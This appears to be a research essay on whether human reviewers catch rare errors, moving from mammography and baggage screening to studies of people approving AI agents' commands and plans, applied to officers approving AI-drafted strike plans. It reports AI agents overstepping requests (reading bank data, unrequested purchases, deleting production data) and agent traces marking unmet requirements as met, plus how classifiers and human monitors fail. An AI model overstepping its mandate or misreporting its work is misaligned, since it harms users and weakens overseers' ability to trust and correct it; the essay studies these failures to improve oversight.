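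The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Reporting a healthy woman's mammogram as abnormal leads to further tests in the clinic, but has no effect on anyone's treatment in the laboratory. A radiologist might report more doubtful cases in the laboratory for that reason alone. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. That is a good answer to the suggestion that the radiologists were careless in the clinic, but it doesn't address the different consequences of a false alarm.

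A cleaner experiment would be very hard to run. If researchers raised the share of cancers in a clinic to even 10%, the radiologists would notice at once, and they could not ask busy radiologists to read thousands of normal mammograms in a laboratory. The number of cancers was also small, and 15 misses in 50 are compatible with a true miss rate from about 19% to 44%.

Other evidence makes it more plausible that rarity affects radiologists. In a 2003 laboratory study, Gur and colleagues found that prevalence did not change radiologists' overall ability to distinguish abnormal images from normal ones. When they reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that the radiologists' confidence ratings changed with prevalence in a way that suggested a shift in criterion. Specialists who examine cells for signs of cervical cancer show similar effects.

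*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* suggests that the rarity of cancer may cause about half of the misses in breast screening. That figure depends on attributing the whole difference in miss rates between the clinic and the laboratory to rarity, so it is probably best treated as an upper estimate.

### Planted targets or a second reader

Breast Screen Victoria, in Australia, has two radiologists read each mammogram independently and asks a third to settle any disagreement. This doubles the initial work, so Chen and Howe tested whether the second reader's time would be better spent on catch trials, planted images that always contain a target.

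In their alternative, only one person read each ordinary image at first. That person also read enough planted images to match the workload of double reading, and received feedback on them. The planted images made up about 42% of the total and raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Chen and Howe told the participants about the planted images, because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists. In both arrangements, other participants then reviewed doubtful or suspicious images.

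The participants were mainly students, and none of the images were real mammograms. In the first experiment, people looked for a faint letter T and ignored Ls. In the second, they looked for discs with fuzzy edges, which stood for malignant tumours, and ignored discs with sharp edges, which stood for benign ones. For each experiment, Chen and Howe put the odds at about nine to one that catch trials gave a higher hit rate than double reading.

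But false alarms nearly tripled in the second experiment, to about 20%, and people showed no sign of getting better at telling the two kinds of disc apart. In the first experiment, where targets were easier to distinguish, the odds that sensitivity had improved were about three to one. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial.

The experiments were small, with seven pairs of first readers in each, so they do not prove that catch trials fail to help trained radiologists. They suggest that planted targets mainly lower the criterion, even when they are far more frequent than airport TIP images. Recalling a fifth of healthy women would be unacceptable for a screening service, but an officer whose misses could start a war might reasonably accept that false-alarm rate.

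Planted targets may not help people find other kinds of target, as in the letter search where every probe contained the same target. Chen and Howe describe an earlier baggage experiment in which people searched for both water bottles and guns, and putting a water bottle in 44% of the images did not help them find guns, which appeared in 1%. A library of fictional guns may therefore do little to help screeners detect an unfamiliar bomb.

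### Misses that nobody discovers

Radiologists eventually learn about some of their misses, because an undetected cancer usually grows. An interval cancer is one found after a negative screening and before the next scheduled one. Interval cancers make up about 15–40% of the cancers in a screened population, according to *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations on breast screening. Not all of them are misses, because some were not visible at the earlier screening.

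Radiologists can look for missed cancers by going back to the earlier mammograms. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* reports that in some studies up to half of the cancers had left visible signs there, ranging from minor findings that looked benign to obvious misses. Evans and colleagues cite estimates of the miss rate from 10% to 35%, which vary partly with whether the reviewer knew about the later cancer. Investigators who examine an approved plan after a disaster would face the same difficulty, because an error can look obvious to someone who knows the outcome.

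Airports have no equivalent of the interval cancer, which is diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. If a passenger carries a knife onto an aircraft and never takes it out, the airport has no record of the miss. Tests with planted objects can measure what share of such items screeners catch, but not how many real ones reach the checkpoint.

An airport can roughly estimate how many common items its screeners miss. Suppose they find 80 guns in a year and detect 80% of guns in covert tests. Then about 100 guns arrived, and about 20 got through. This assumes that passengers' guns are as easy to see as the testers'. If some passengers hide theirs better, the true number of misses is higher.

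The method can't usefully estimate how many bombs screeners miss. An airport that has never found a bomb would estimate that none had got through, even if its screeners had missed a well-hidden one. A headquarters whose reviewers have never caught a disastrous plan would have the same problem.

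## Experiments on people supervising reliable automation

The officer reviews work that a machine has already done and knows that the machine is nearly always right, whereas screeners and radiologists judge images for themselves. Pilots and plant operators were supervising reliable machines long before AI systems drafted plans. In many experiments, people supervising a machine miss faults that they would have caught by doing the whole job themselves, though psychologists disagree about whether this shows carelessness.

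### What automation leaves to the operator

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to a human operator, who has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Both duties require skill and knowledge that operators gain by running the plant themselves, and automation takes that practice away. Something has usually gone wrong when an operator has to take over, so the job then requires more skill than normal operation does.

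Physical skills fade without use. Knowledge of how an industrial plant behaves also fades, because people remember best what they recall often. Operators also need to know the plant's current state, and those who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. Similarly, an officer who has spent two years approving AI-drafted plans may no longer remember why planners avoid a certain route, and may know little about this morning's fuel stocks.

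Bainbridge thought that watching the machine was no easier than taking over from it. She cited Mackworth's work as proof that nobody can watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour, though later experiments don't support so strong a claim. She also argued that, fatigue aside, a computer applies its rules faster than a person can and weighs more factors, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. If management installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it isn't clear why the operator should overrule it. In the third DASH experiment, the best tool's plans met the standard about twice as often as the human planners' plans. An officer who disagrees with such a tool has some reason to suspect that the tool is right.

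The first supervisors of an automated plant are often former manual operators, and later generations won't have their skills. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

She also considered the common suggestion of artificially increasing the number of signals to keep operators alert. She argued that making the computer fail more often would be a mistake because operators would stop trusting it. She cited a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the aid added to their work. The objection about trust is weaker for planted test plans, as long as officers know that the headquarters, not the tool, planted the errors.

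### Faults that the software missed

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured how many failures operators miss, which Bainbridge had not done. Participants in a flight simulation on a desktop computer tracked a moving target and managed the aircraft's fuel by hand. Software monitored the gauges for malfunctions, and participants had to catch any that it missed.

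*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the procedure for a group of 24 people. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. When the software detected one, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had moved off centre. For some participants, the software caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute period, and for others it caught nine. For the rest, it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes.

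Participants whose software alternated in reliability caught about 82% of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose software had constant reliability caught about 33%. The two groups had done equally well when monitoring by hand. The difference was not significant in the first ten minutes, but it grew over the four half-hour sessions. When the experimenters switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up.

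Rarity can't explain this difference, because both groups had to catch an average of 4.5 malfunctions every ten minutes. Among people whose software performed consistently, those whose software missed seven malfunctions did not do significantly better than those whose software missed two, although each subgroup was too small to rule out a moderate difference. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that people form a view of a consistent system early and stop questioning it, while changes in a system's performance keep them open-minded.

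When monitoring the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the software was. They had little reason to look away, so trusting the software hardly affected what they saw. Someone who is also steering and pumping fuel has to turn away from those tasks to look at the gauges, and it is easy to check them less often when the software seems reliable. Mackworth's observers got worse even though they had only one task, but the double jumps they watched for were over in a moment, while a displaced pointer stayed visible for up to ten seconds.

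A staff officer with a radio to answer and a briefing to prepare is closer to the participant with three tasks. The plan won't disappear after ten seconds, so the officer's other duties take away time to read it rather than chances to see it. Removing those duties would reduce the competition for the officer's attention, but the plans waiting in the queue would still compete with the one on the screen.

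### Near-perfect systems and the first failure

Even the better software in that experiment missed one malfunction in eight. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested more realistic levels of reliability. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays, and the researchers measured whether they detected a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic reliability severely impaired monitoring, and performance fell further as participants gained experience with the system and when the displays were more demanding.

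Trust in the system rose with its reliability. Bailey (2004) also reports, in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, that operators who said they trusted automation more and used it more often were poorer monitors. This is a correlation, and people who check less may trust automation more because they see fewer of its errors. Either way, an officer's confidence in a tool is poor evidence that the officer is supervising it well.

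In another experiment, *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people monitored three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. They spread their attention fairly evenly, and their detection of failures was mostly the same across the three. They may have treated the displays as one system, since they watched all of them in the same session. Even the 95% display was far less reliable than a tool that produces one bad plan in 10,000.

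The participants in that study failed to notice the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm draws attention, whereas nothing on the screen indicates a miss. Similarly, an officer would be more likely to notice that the tool had marked a safe plan as risky than that it had marked a dangerous plan as safe.

For a plan reviewer, the most relevant test is a system's first serious failure after a long run of good work. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) put a single automation failure into a 30-minute session, and people busy with other tasks were less likely to detect it late in the session than early on. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) studied first failures in a simulated life-support system, where the automated diagnosis disappeared for some participants and was wrong for others. Wrong diagnoses reduced accuracy much more than missing ones did. A headquarters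 therefore can't assume that officers who cope well when the planning tool crashes will also cope when it is wrong.

Each person can experience a first failure only once, so these experiments yield one observation per participant. If five people in a group of 20 missed the failure, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 49%. The automation also works reliably for only a few minutes or hours in the laboratory, whereas an officer might spend months approving sound plans.

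In Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), operators of a simulated process plant used an automated aid that diagnosed faults, and they could open readings to check each diagnosis before acting on it. Some operators saw the aid make mistakes during training, while the others were only told that it could. Those who had seen mistakes checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but still less than they needed to. Training for plan reviewers could include the same experience, with the tool proposing a disastrous plan and the reviewers learning afterwards what they had approved.

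### Following the machine's advice

Mosier and Skitka studied automation bias in pilots and students. In an experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), professional airline pilots flew a simulator in which the automation sometimes silently failed to carry out an instruction, such as a change of heading. Pilots who missed such a failure made an error of omission. The automation also gave a false warning of an engine fire, which the other indicators did not support. The pilots generally shut down the engine, which was an error of commission. Many later remembered seeing other signs of fire, although there had been none.

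Such false memories would complicate any inquiry into an approved plan. An officer might sincerely remember checking who owned the radar station, when the only evidence on the screen was the tool's estimate that the risk was low.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students track a target and watch gauges, either alone or with an automated aid that told them when to respond. Students without the aid responded to 97% of the critical events, while those with it responded to 59% of the events it failed to announce. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always right.

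The same researchers then tried several remedies. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Holding them accountable for other things, such as their response speed, did not help. A headquarters that questions its reviewers mainly about delays would therefore be using the wrong kind of accountability. Among the airline pilots, accountability imposed by the experimenters had no significant effect, but pilots who felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. This may be because conscientious pilots both feel more responsible and check more carefully.

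Training students about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission. The training may have taught them to doubt instructions, which wouldn't help with an unannounced failure because there is no instruction to doubt. Two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong advice. Both people could see the same aid, and each may have relied on it or on the other. A second officer would probably add more if they judged the plan from other sources before seeing the tool's recommendation.

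Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested a task closer to the officer's work, in which participants at a simulated command post matched artillery units to enemy targets. Wrong advice did more harm when the software was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time. At the higher reliability, people also did worse with software that recommended a choice than with software that only organised the information. A planning tool that displayed fuel, distances and protected sites without ranking the options might therefore be easier to overrule, though it would leave the officer with more work.

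### General experience with AI

Most of those aids were conventional automation. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied advice from AI in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents judged whether aircraft in images belonged to their own side or the enemy, and could change their answer after receiving advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. The experimenters varied how competent the adviser sounded. They measured how often people switched, which let them detect both automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to follow a machine even when it is right.

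People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Respondents' choices also depended on how difficult the task was, how confident they were in themselves and how competent the adviser was described as being.

Bailey and Scerbo's participants got worse with experience, but their experience was with one reliable system, whereas Horowitz and Kahn asked what people knew about AI in general. An officer could understand language models well and still stop reading the target list after a thousand sound plans. A survey task can't reproduce that long record, and a wrong answer about a picture has no consequences.

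*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the United States Military Academy with the general public and found that the military sample had better calibrated views of AI and was less susceptible to automation bias. It suggests that training in decision-making and in AI can reduce the risk. It notes another danger besides automation bias, which is that senior commanders may adopt a flawed system or decide how the organisation will use it. An officer ordered to clear plans in seconds might approve a bad one without particularly trusting the tool.

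### Complacency or sensible sampling

Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected that missed failures alone don't prove complacency. Someone watching several things has to divide their attention, and the best division gives little to a source that seldom goes wrong. In Parasuraman's simulation, a fault stayed visible for 10 seconds. Someone who glanced at a gauge every 20 seconds would catch only half of such faults, yet that schedule might be the best available if tracking the target needed the rest of their attention. The experimenters had asked participants to focus on tracking and fuel. On this view, people are complacent only if they check less often than the best schedule requires, so researchers have to measure where people look as well as what they miss.

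The same is true of plans under the checking threshold, because a rare error is worth looking for only if it would do enough damage. An officer who skimmed routine supply plans and missed a bad one might have been unlucky rather than complacent. Skimming plans for a strike near a nuclear-armed neighbour in the same way would be indefensible.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to calculate the best schedule for dividing attention in a flight simulation of this kind. It assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention and found that the same strategy was best however reliable the automation was. In earlier data, participants with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than this strategy would have allowed. But their monitoring improved over time, whereas growing complacency would have made it worse.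 These results suggest that this group did monitor poorly, but that complacency may not have been the cause. This conclusion depends on the penalties in the model, which participants may have weighed differently.

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey accepted that researchers need to compare people's checking with a standard. They pointed to studies that recorded eye movements or which readings people opened. In one, the automation failed, and the air traffic controllers who then missed a conflict between aircraft had looked at the radar display less. Parasuraman and Manzey treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people allocate attention, which depends on the person, the situation and the system. When people check less and nothing bad happens, they have more reason to check less the next time. The two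 researchers found both problems in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency.

In later experiments with the simulated process plant, some operators opened every reading they needed to expose a wrong diagnosis and followed the diagnosis anyway. Sensible sampling can explain why people skip a check, such as an officer who never opens the target list, but it can't explain these errors. An officer could make the same kind of error by reading that the target is a neighbour's radar station and still approving the strike.

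A headquarters could distinguish the two explanations by varying the stakes of the plans and recording which parts its officers open and how long they spend there. An officer who samples sensibly should read plans for strikes near a border far more closely than plans for supply flights, even as the tool's good record grows, and should check more after learning that the error rate has risen. A complacent officer would read both kinds of plan less and less, and would be slow to increase checking after learning of the rise.

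The test must also separate the officer's interests from the country's. An officer may skim because nobody rewards careful reading, in which case planting errors and paying a bonus for finding them should change that quickly. If officers kept skimming even when checking was clearly in their interest, complacency would be the better explanation, and training that exposes them to the tool's failures, or fewer competing duties, would be more promising than a larger bonus.

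## Experiments and usage records from people reviewing AI agents

The pilots and students in those experiments supervised software with narrow jobs, such as watching gauges. AI agents are language models that carry out long tasks by editing files, running commands or using websites. Their users review far more varied actions and decide whether each may go ahead, much as the officer does. Most of the research on how well users do this dates from 2026. People missed about half of the errors in studies where errors were common, and most of them in the one experiment where errors were rare.

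### One dangerous command per session

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, shows the user a permission prompt before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how people respond to these prompts. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

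Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. An automated classifier, a language model that decides whether each action may run, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). It blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop looks like a vigilance decrement, or like observers' growing reluctance to report a target as they learn that targets are rare, but it could also come from differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people, and Anthropic does not report assigning session length at random. Testers who approve everything at a glance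 get through more prompts, so they may be over-represented after the fiftieth. That would lower the catch rate even if nobody's attention had changed.

A better test would randomly place the dangerous command at either the fifth or the fifty-fifth prompt and have every tester work through at least 55 prompts.

### Why real users might do better or worse

The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own code. Someone who approves the deletion of files in a disposable test environment may have judged, correctly, that it doesn't matter. Developers working on their own projects have more reason to read the prompt. It is also unclear how many testers would have recognised the command as dangerous if asked directly. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and a subtler command would probably have fooled even more testers.

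Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the classifier as the default. Because Anthropic also built the classifier, an independent replication would be valuable. The choice of commands matters most, because Anthropic designed the classifier to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, and a clearly dangerous command is likely to be one of these.

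The experiment also gives no false-alarm rate for either side, and a reviewer who refused every command would have scored 100%. Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of permission prompts in ordinary work. If the testers refused safe commands at that rate, their d′ was roughly 0.8 and their criterion roughly 1.5. That is very low sensitivity for a command meant to be clearly dangerous. The most likely explanation is that many testers never read it.

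### Approved commands and rejected plans

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were fine. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks many users approve by reflex.

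Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any shell command and another 43% whose rules were almost as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. These users have largely stopped reviewing, and the 97% doesn't include the actions they no longer see.

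Software practitioners describe their own habits more favourably. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 107 about permissions. Of those surveyed, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About three-quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and one interviewee had seen an agent ask to delete the whole C drive.

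If the testers in Anthropic's experiment had checked risky requests that closely, far more than 13.6% should have refused a clearly dangerous command. The two groups differ, though, and people may overestimate their own care. Focusing on risky kinds of request still makes sense if the danger is evident from the kind of request. An officer who closely reads every plan for a strike near a border would catch the radar station only if the plan showed that it was near a border.

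Claude Code users treat plans very differently from commands, rejecting 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Anthropic cites this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more. But users also reject plans because they want something else. A plan often gives them their first view of how the agent has interpreted a request, and rejecting it is an easy way to steer the work that follows, whereas refusing a single command mostly interrupts a job they want done.

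*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study, supports the second reading. In it, 12 employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and proposes a plan that the user can edit before it starts. Seven of the 12 added preferences to the plan, and several changed their goal after seeing some of the results. But participants missed plain errors. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of the 12 completed attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer.

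The rejection rate can't show whether people read plans more carefully than commands, because it barely changes when they miss a dangerous plan. Suppose a user dislikes 38 plans in 100 and one of the others is dangerous. The user will reject 39 plans if they find the dangerous one and 38 if they miss it. Similarly, an officer could send a plan back three times over its route and timings, then approve the fourth version with the radar station still on the target list. To compare how carefully people read plans and commands, Anthropic would have to plant the same kinds of error in both.

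The 39% figure suggests that these users often receive unwelcome plans. The low-prevalence effect should therefore be weak for them, and their behaviour is little evidence of how an officer would behave with a tool that almost always produces acceptable plans.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, including only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm, and again from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live production database.

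Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% for sessions run with the classifier. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how the pipeline selects sessions. Suppose, for illustration, that it flags 1% of manual sessions and 3% of classifier sessions. Serious unrequested harm would then occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all classifier sessions, and manual approval would look slightly safer. If the pipeline flags both at the same rate, serious unrequested harm was less common in these users' classifier sessions, but the classifier may not be the reason. People chose their own mode, and those who chose the classifier may have worked on different projects or given clearer instructions.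 A model also assigned the grades, and any mistakes it made would matter less if they were equally common in both groups.

In the experiment, every tester faced a command that the experimenters knew was dangerous, but the setting was artificial. The usage records come from real work, but nobody knows how many dangerous actions users faced or how many they stopped. The results agree, which makes it more likely that routine approval gives weak protection, but they don't establish how often developers miss dangerous actions at work.

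### Defects that pass every check

Errors in plans are more often like silent defects, which no automatic check or visible failure reveals, than like an obviously dangerous command to wipe a disk. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied silent defects with 36 programmers, most of whom rated their Python skills as intermediate. Each completed six short tasks in which a coding agent wrote a function. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, with a comment that pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

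Programmers fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix it (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A headquarters therefore couldn't find its missed errors by asking officers which approvals they felt unsure about. Time spent was a better sign of a missed defect, since programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they didn't. Some of that difference may be the time needed to repair a defect after finding it.

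Programmers made at least one check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of the 71 tasks, so few of the missed defects came from not checking at all. In 23 of those 65 tasks, the checks were only generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 tasks, programmers produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

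One task shows why generic checks fail. The agent had to add up a club member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example again wouldn't necessarily reveal this. A test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero, but the programmer has to suspect refunds before thinking of that test. Similarly, an officer may work hard at rereading a whole plan without asking who owns the radar station.

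More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. The six beginners fixed 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Fix rates varied even more between defects, from 8% to 75%, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the experimenters chose.

The programmers' success rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after they had seen how their first three solutions had done. They made extra checks about as often as before but recognised defects more often. This fits the older finding that people check automation more thoroughly after seeing it fail, although practice may explain part of the gain.

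A visible failure may keep people alert only briefly. Programmers fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases (50%) when it came immediately after a task that had visibly failed, but in only one of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. If the difference is real, a single success is enough to make people complacent again, and test plans would have to be planted very often to keep an officer alert.

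But the 9% comes from six people. One success in 11 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 41%, even before accounting for most of the six contributing two tasks each. Fading alertness also doesn't easily explain a rate as low as 9%. When the silent defect came before the visible failure in a round, programmers fixed it 39% of the time. That is only a rough baseline, because by the second round these programmers had already seen a visible failure in the first. But if the alertness simply wore off, success should have returned to somewhere near that baseline. Dissanayake and colleagues report that the difference remains statistically significant after they adjust for task difficulty, but they call the result suggestive, and a larger study could easily overturn it.

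### A process that looks reasonable

The programmers could run the code. People who use an agent for research often have only its trace, a record of the steps it took and the reasons it gave. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people finished answers from Magentic-UI and asked whether each was correct. Two-thirds of the answers were wrong. The participants saw summaries of the trace in three designs, each with its own set of questions:

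| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Text with links to evidence | 52% | 83% |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

The ranking of the designs is tentative because the questions may have differed in difficulty. People's explanations are more informative. Those who accepted an agent's wrong answer often gave reasons such as "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." The flowchart showed the process most clearly, and people using it detected errors least often. A sensible sequence of steps can still include a badly executed one, just as a well-reasoned plan can rest on a wrong database entry.

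For the third study, the researchers built an improved display around the checklist and compared it with the original trace. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, half of them wrong. Accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one. Based on the published averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from false alarms, which fell from two in 24 correct answers to none.

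The new display did help people find errors faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271, but it also made them more confident when they were wrong. Among those who accepted a wrong answer, average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The checklist put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's trace listed as met, even if it wasn't, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks contributed to the higher confidence. A planning tool that ticks off "target ownership confirmed" based on its own database could reassure an officer in the same way.

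### Actions that go beyond the request

Agents also do things that nobody asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of the 18 actions the assistant attempted went beyond the request. For example, it tried to read the user's bank transactions and buy a $25 airport lounge pass.

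One group of 34 people approved or refused every action separately. They blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8 by the standard formulas. But they may have noticed some of the overreaching actions they approved and chosen not to object. Participants approved an unrequested call to the airport 88% of the time, perhaps because they were glad of it, but approved an unrequested public post about their travels only 21% of the time.

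Another group of 35 people first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent acted. They then approved 67% of the overreaching actions that came back to them, compared with 40% in the group that had no rules. Writing the rules may have made people feel already protected. Yan warns against concluding firmly that the rules caused the difference, because each person's rules determined which actions they saw. Yan also recruited some of this group separately, after the initial random assignment.

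### Planted errors and expert reviewers

Participants in these studies were mostly programmers, technology workers or members of the public. Teachers who check an AI's marking are closer to the officer because they too have professional standards for the work under review. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The teachers scored each video alone, then saw an AI system's scores and reasons and rated how much they agreed. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They warned the teachers that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention the planted errors.

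The teachers objected to 44% of the 26 valid planted errors and 10% of the correct scores, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point ones. Each teacher had formed an opinion before seeing the AI's, which should reduce automation bias, but they still accepted or were neutral about more than half of the errors. Judging a video is partly subjective, and the teachers' own scores agreed only moderately, so some may have let a planted score pass because they thought it defensible.

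Experts also have gaps in their knowledge. In one video about cell division, the narrator placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage. All 12 teachers accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they scored the video on their own, but the AI flagged it. One teacher commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge.

A much larger experiment, with teachers in Greece, tested whether people correct a mistake less often when they think an AI made it (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026, *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*). According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, more than 1,300 teachers saw a piece of student work with a grade that was deliberately too harsh or too lenient. The researchers told some of them that a fellow teacher had given the grade and others that an AI system had.

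The work and the error are the same under both labels, so this design isolates trust in the machine. The label made little difference when the grade was too lenient. When the grade was too harsh, teachers were substantially less likely to correct it if they believed it came from an AI, and this widened what the researchers call the grading fairness gap by 22%. That figure is relative and doesn't measure how many wrong grades the teachers left in place. Professor Rigissa Megalokonomou interprets the result as people taking strictness in an AI for competence.

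The teachers' results show that deference to AI can depend on whether its error is too harsh or too lenient. A planning tool that passes a dangerous strike is too lenient, so by loose analogy an officer would be no more likely to miss the error because a machine had made it, but the analogy is too weak to rely on. The teachers most likely to defer to a harsh AI grade were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. Horowitz and Kahn, by contrast, found that automation bias levelled off among people who knew most about AI. A headquarters' most technically confident officers may therefore not be its best reviewers.

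Doctors face a related task when they sign clinical notes that an AI system has drafted from a recorded consultation. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a planted-error study by Biro and colleagues in which reviewing physicians caught omissions at about the same rate as objective errors. This is relevant to plan review because an omission can make a plan disastrous, for example if the plan doesn't mention that a radar station belongs to a neutral country. But the comparison doesn't show whether the two rates were high or low.

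### People compared with automated checkers

AI checkers have much more trouble with missing facts than with added or altered ones. Fox and colleagues gave them pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error and measured how often the checker scored the flawed note lower. Eight checker designs did so 79% to 94% of the time for added or altered facts, but only 50% to 63% of the time for missing facts, where guessing would give 50%. Checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the conversation and then looked for each one in the note, but the more sensitive version of this method caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, with 6.2% false alarms.

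The classifier's 89% in Anthropic's experiment therefore applies to only one kind of error. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the classifier missed 17%. With so few actions, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. A user who stops to read the prompt knows what they consented to. Some of the 52 actions were in the test because an employee had refused them.

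On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. Low base rates affect automated reviewers as well as human ones. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, a classifier with these error rates would raise about 48 false alarms for each dangerous action it stopped. Claude Code can tolerate these false alarms because the agent usually tries another approach. A headquarters could tolerate them too if its planning tool could redraft a blocked plan within seconds.

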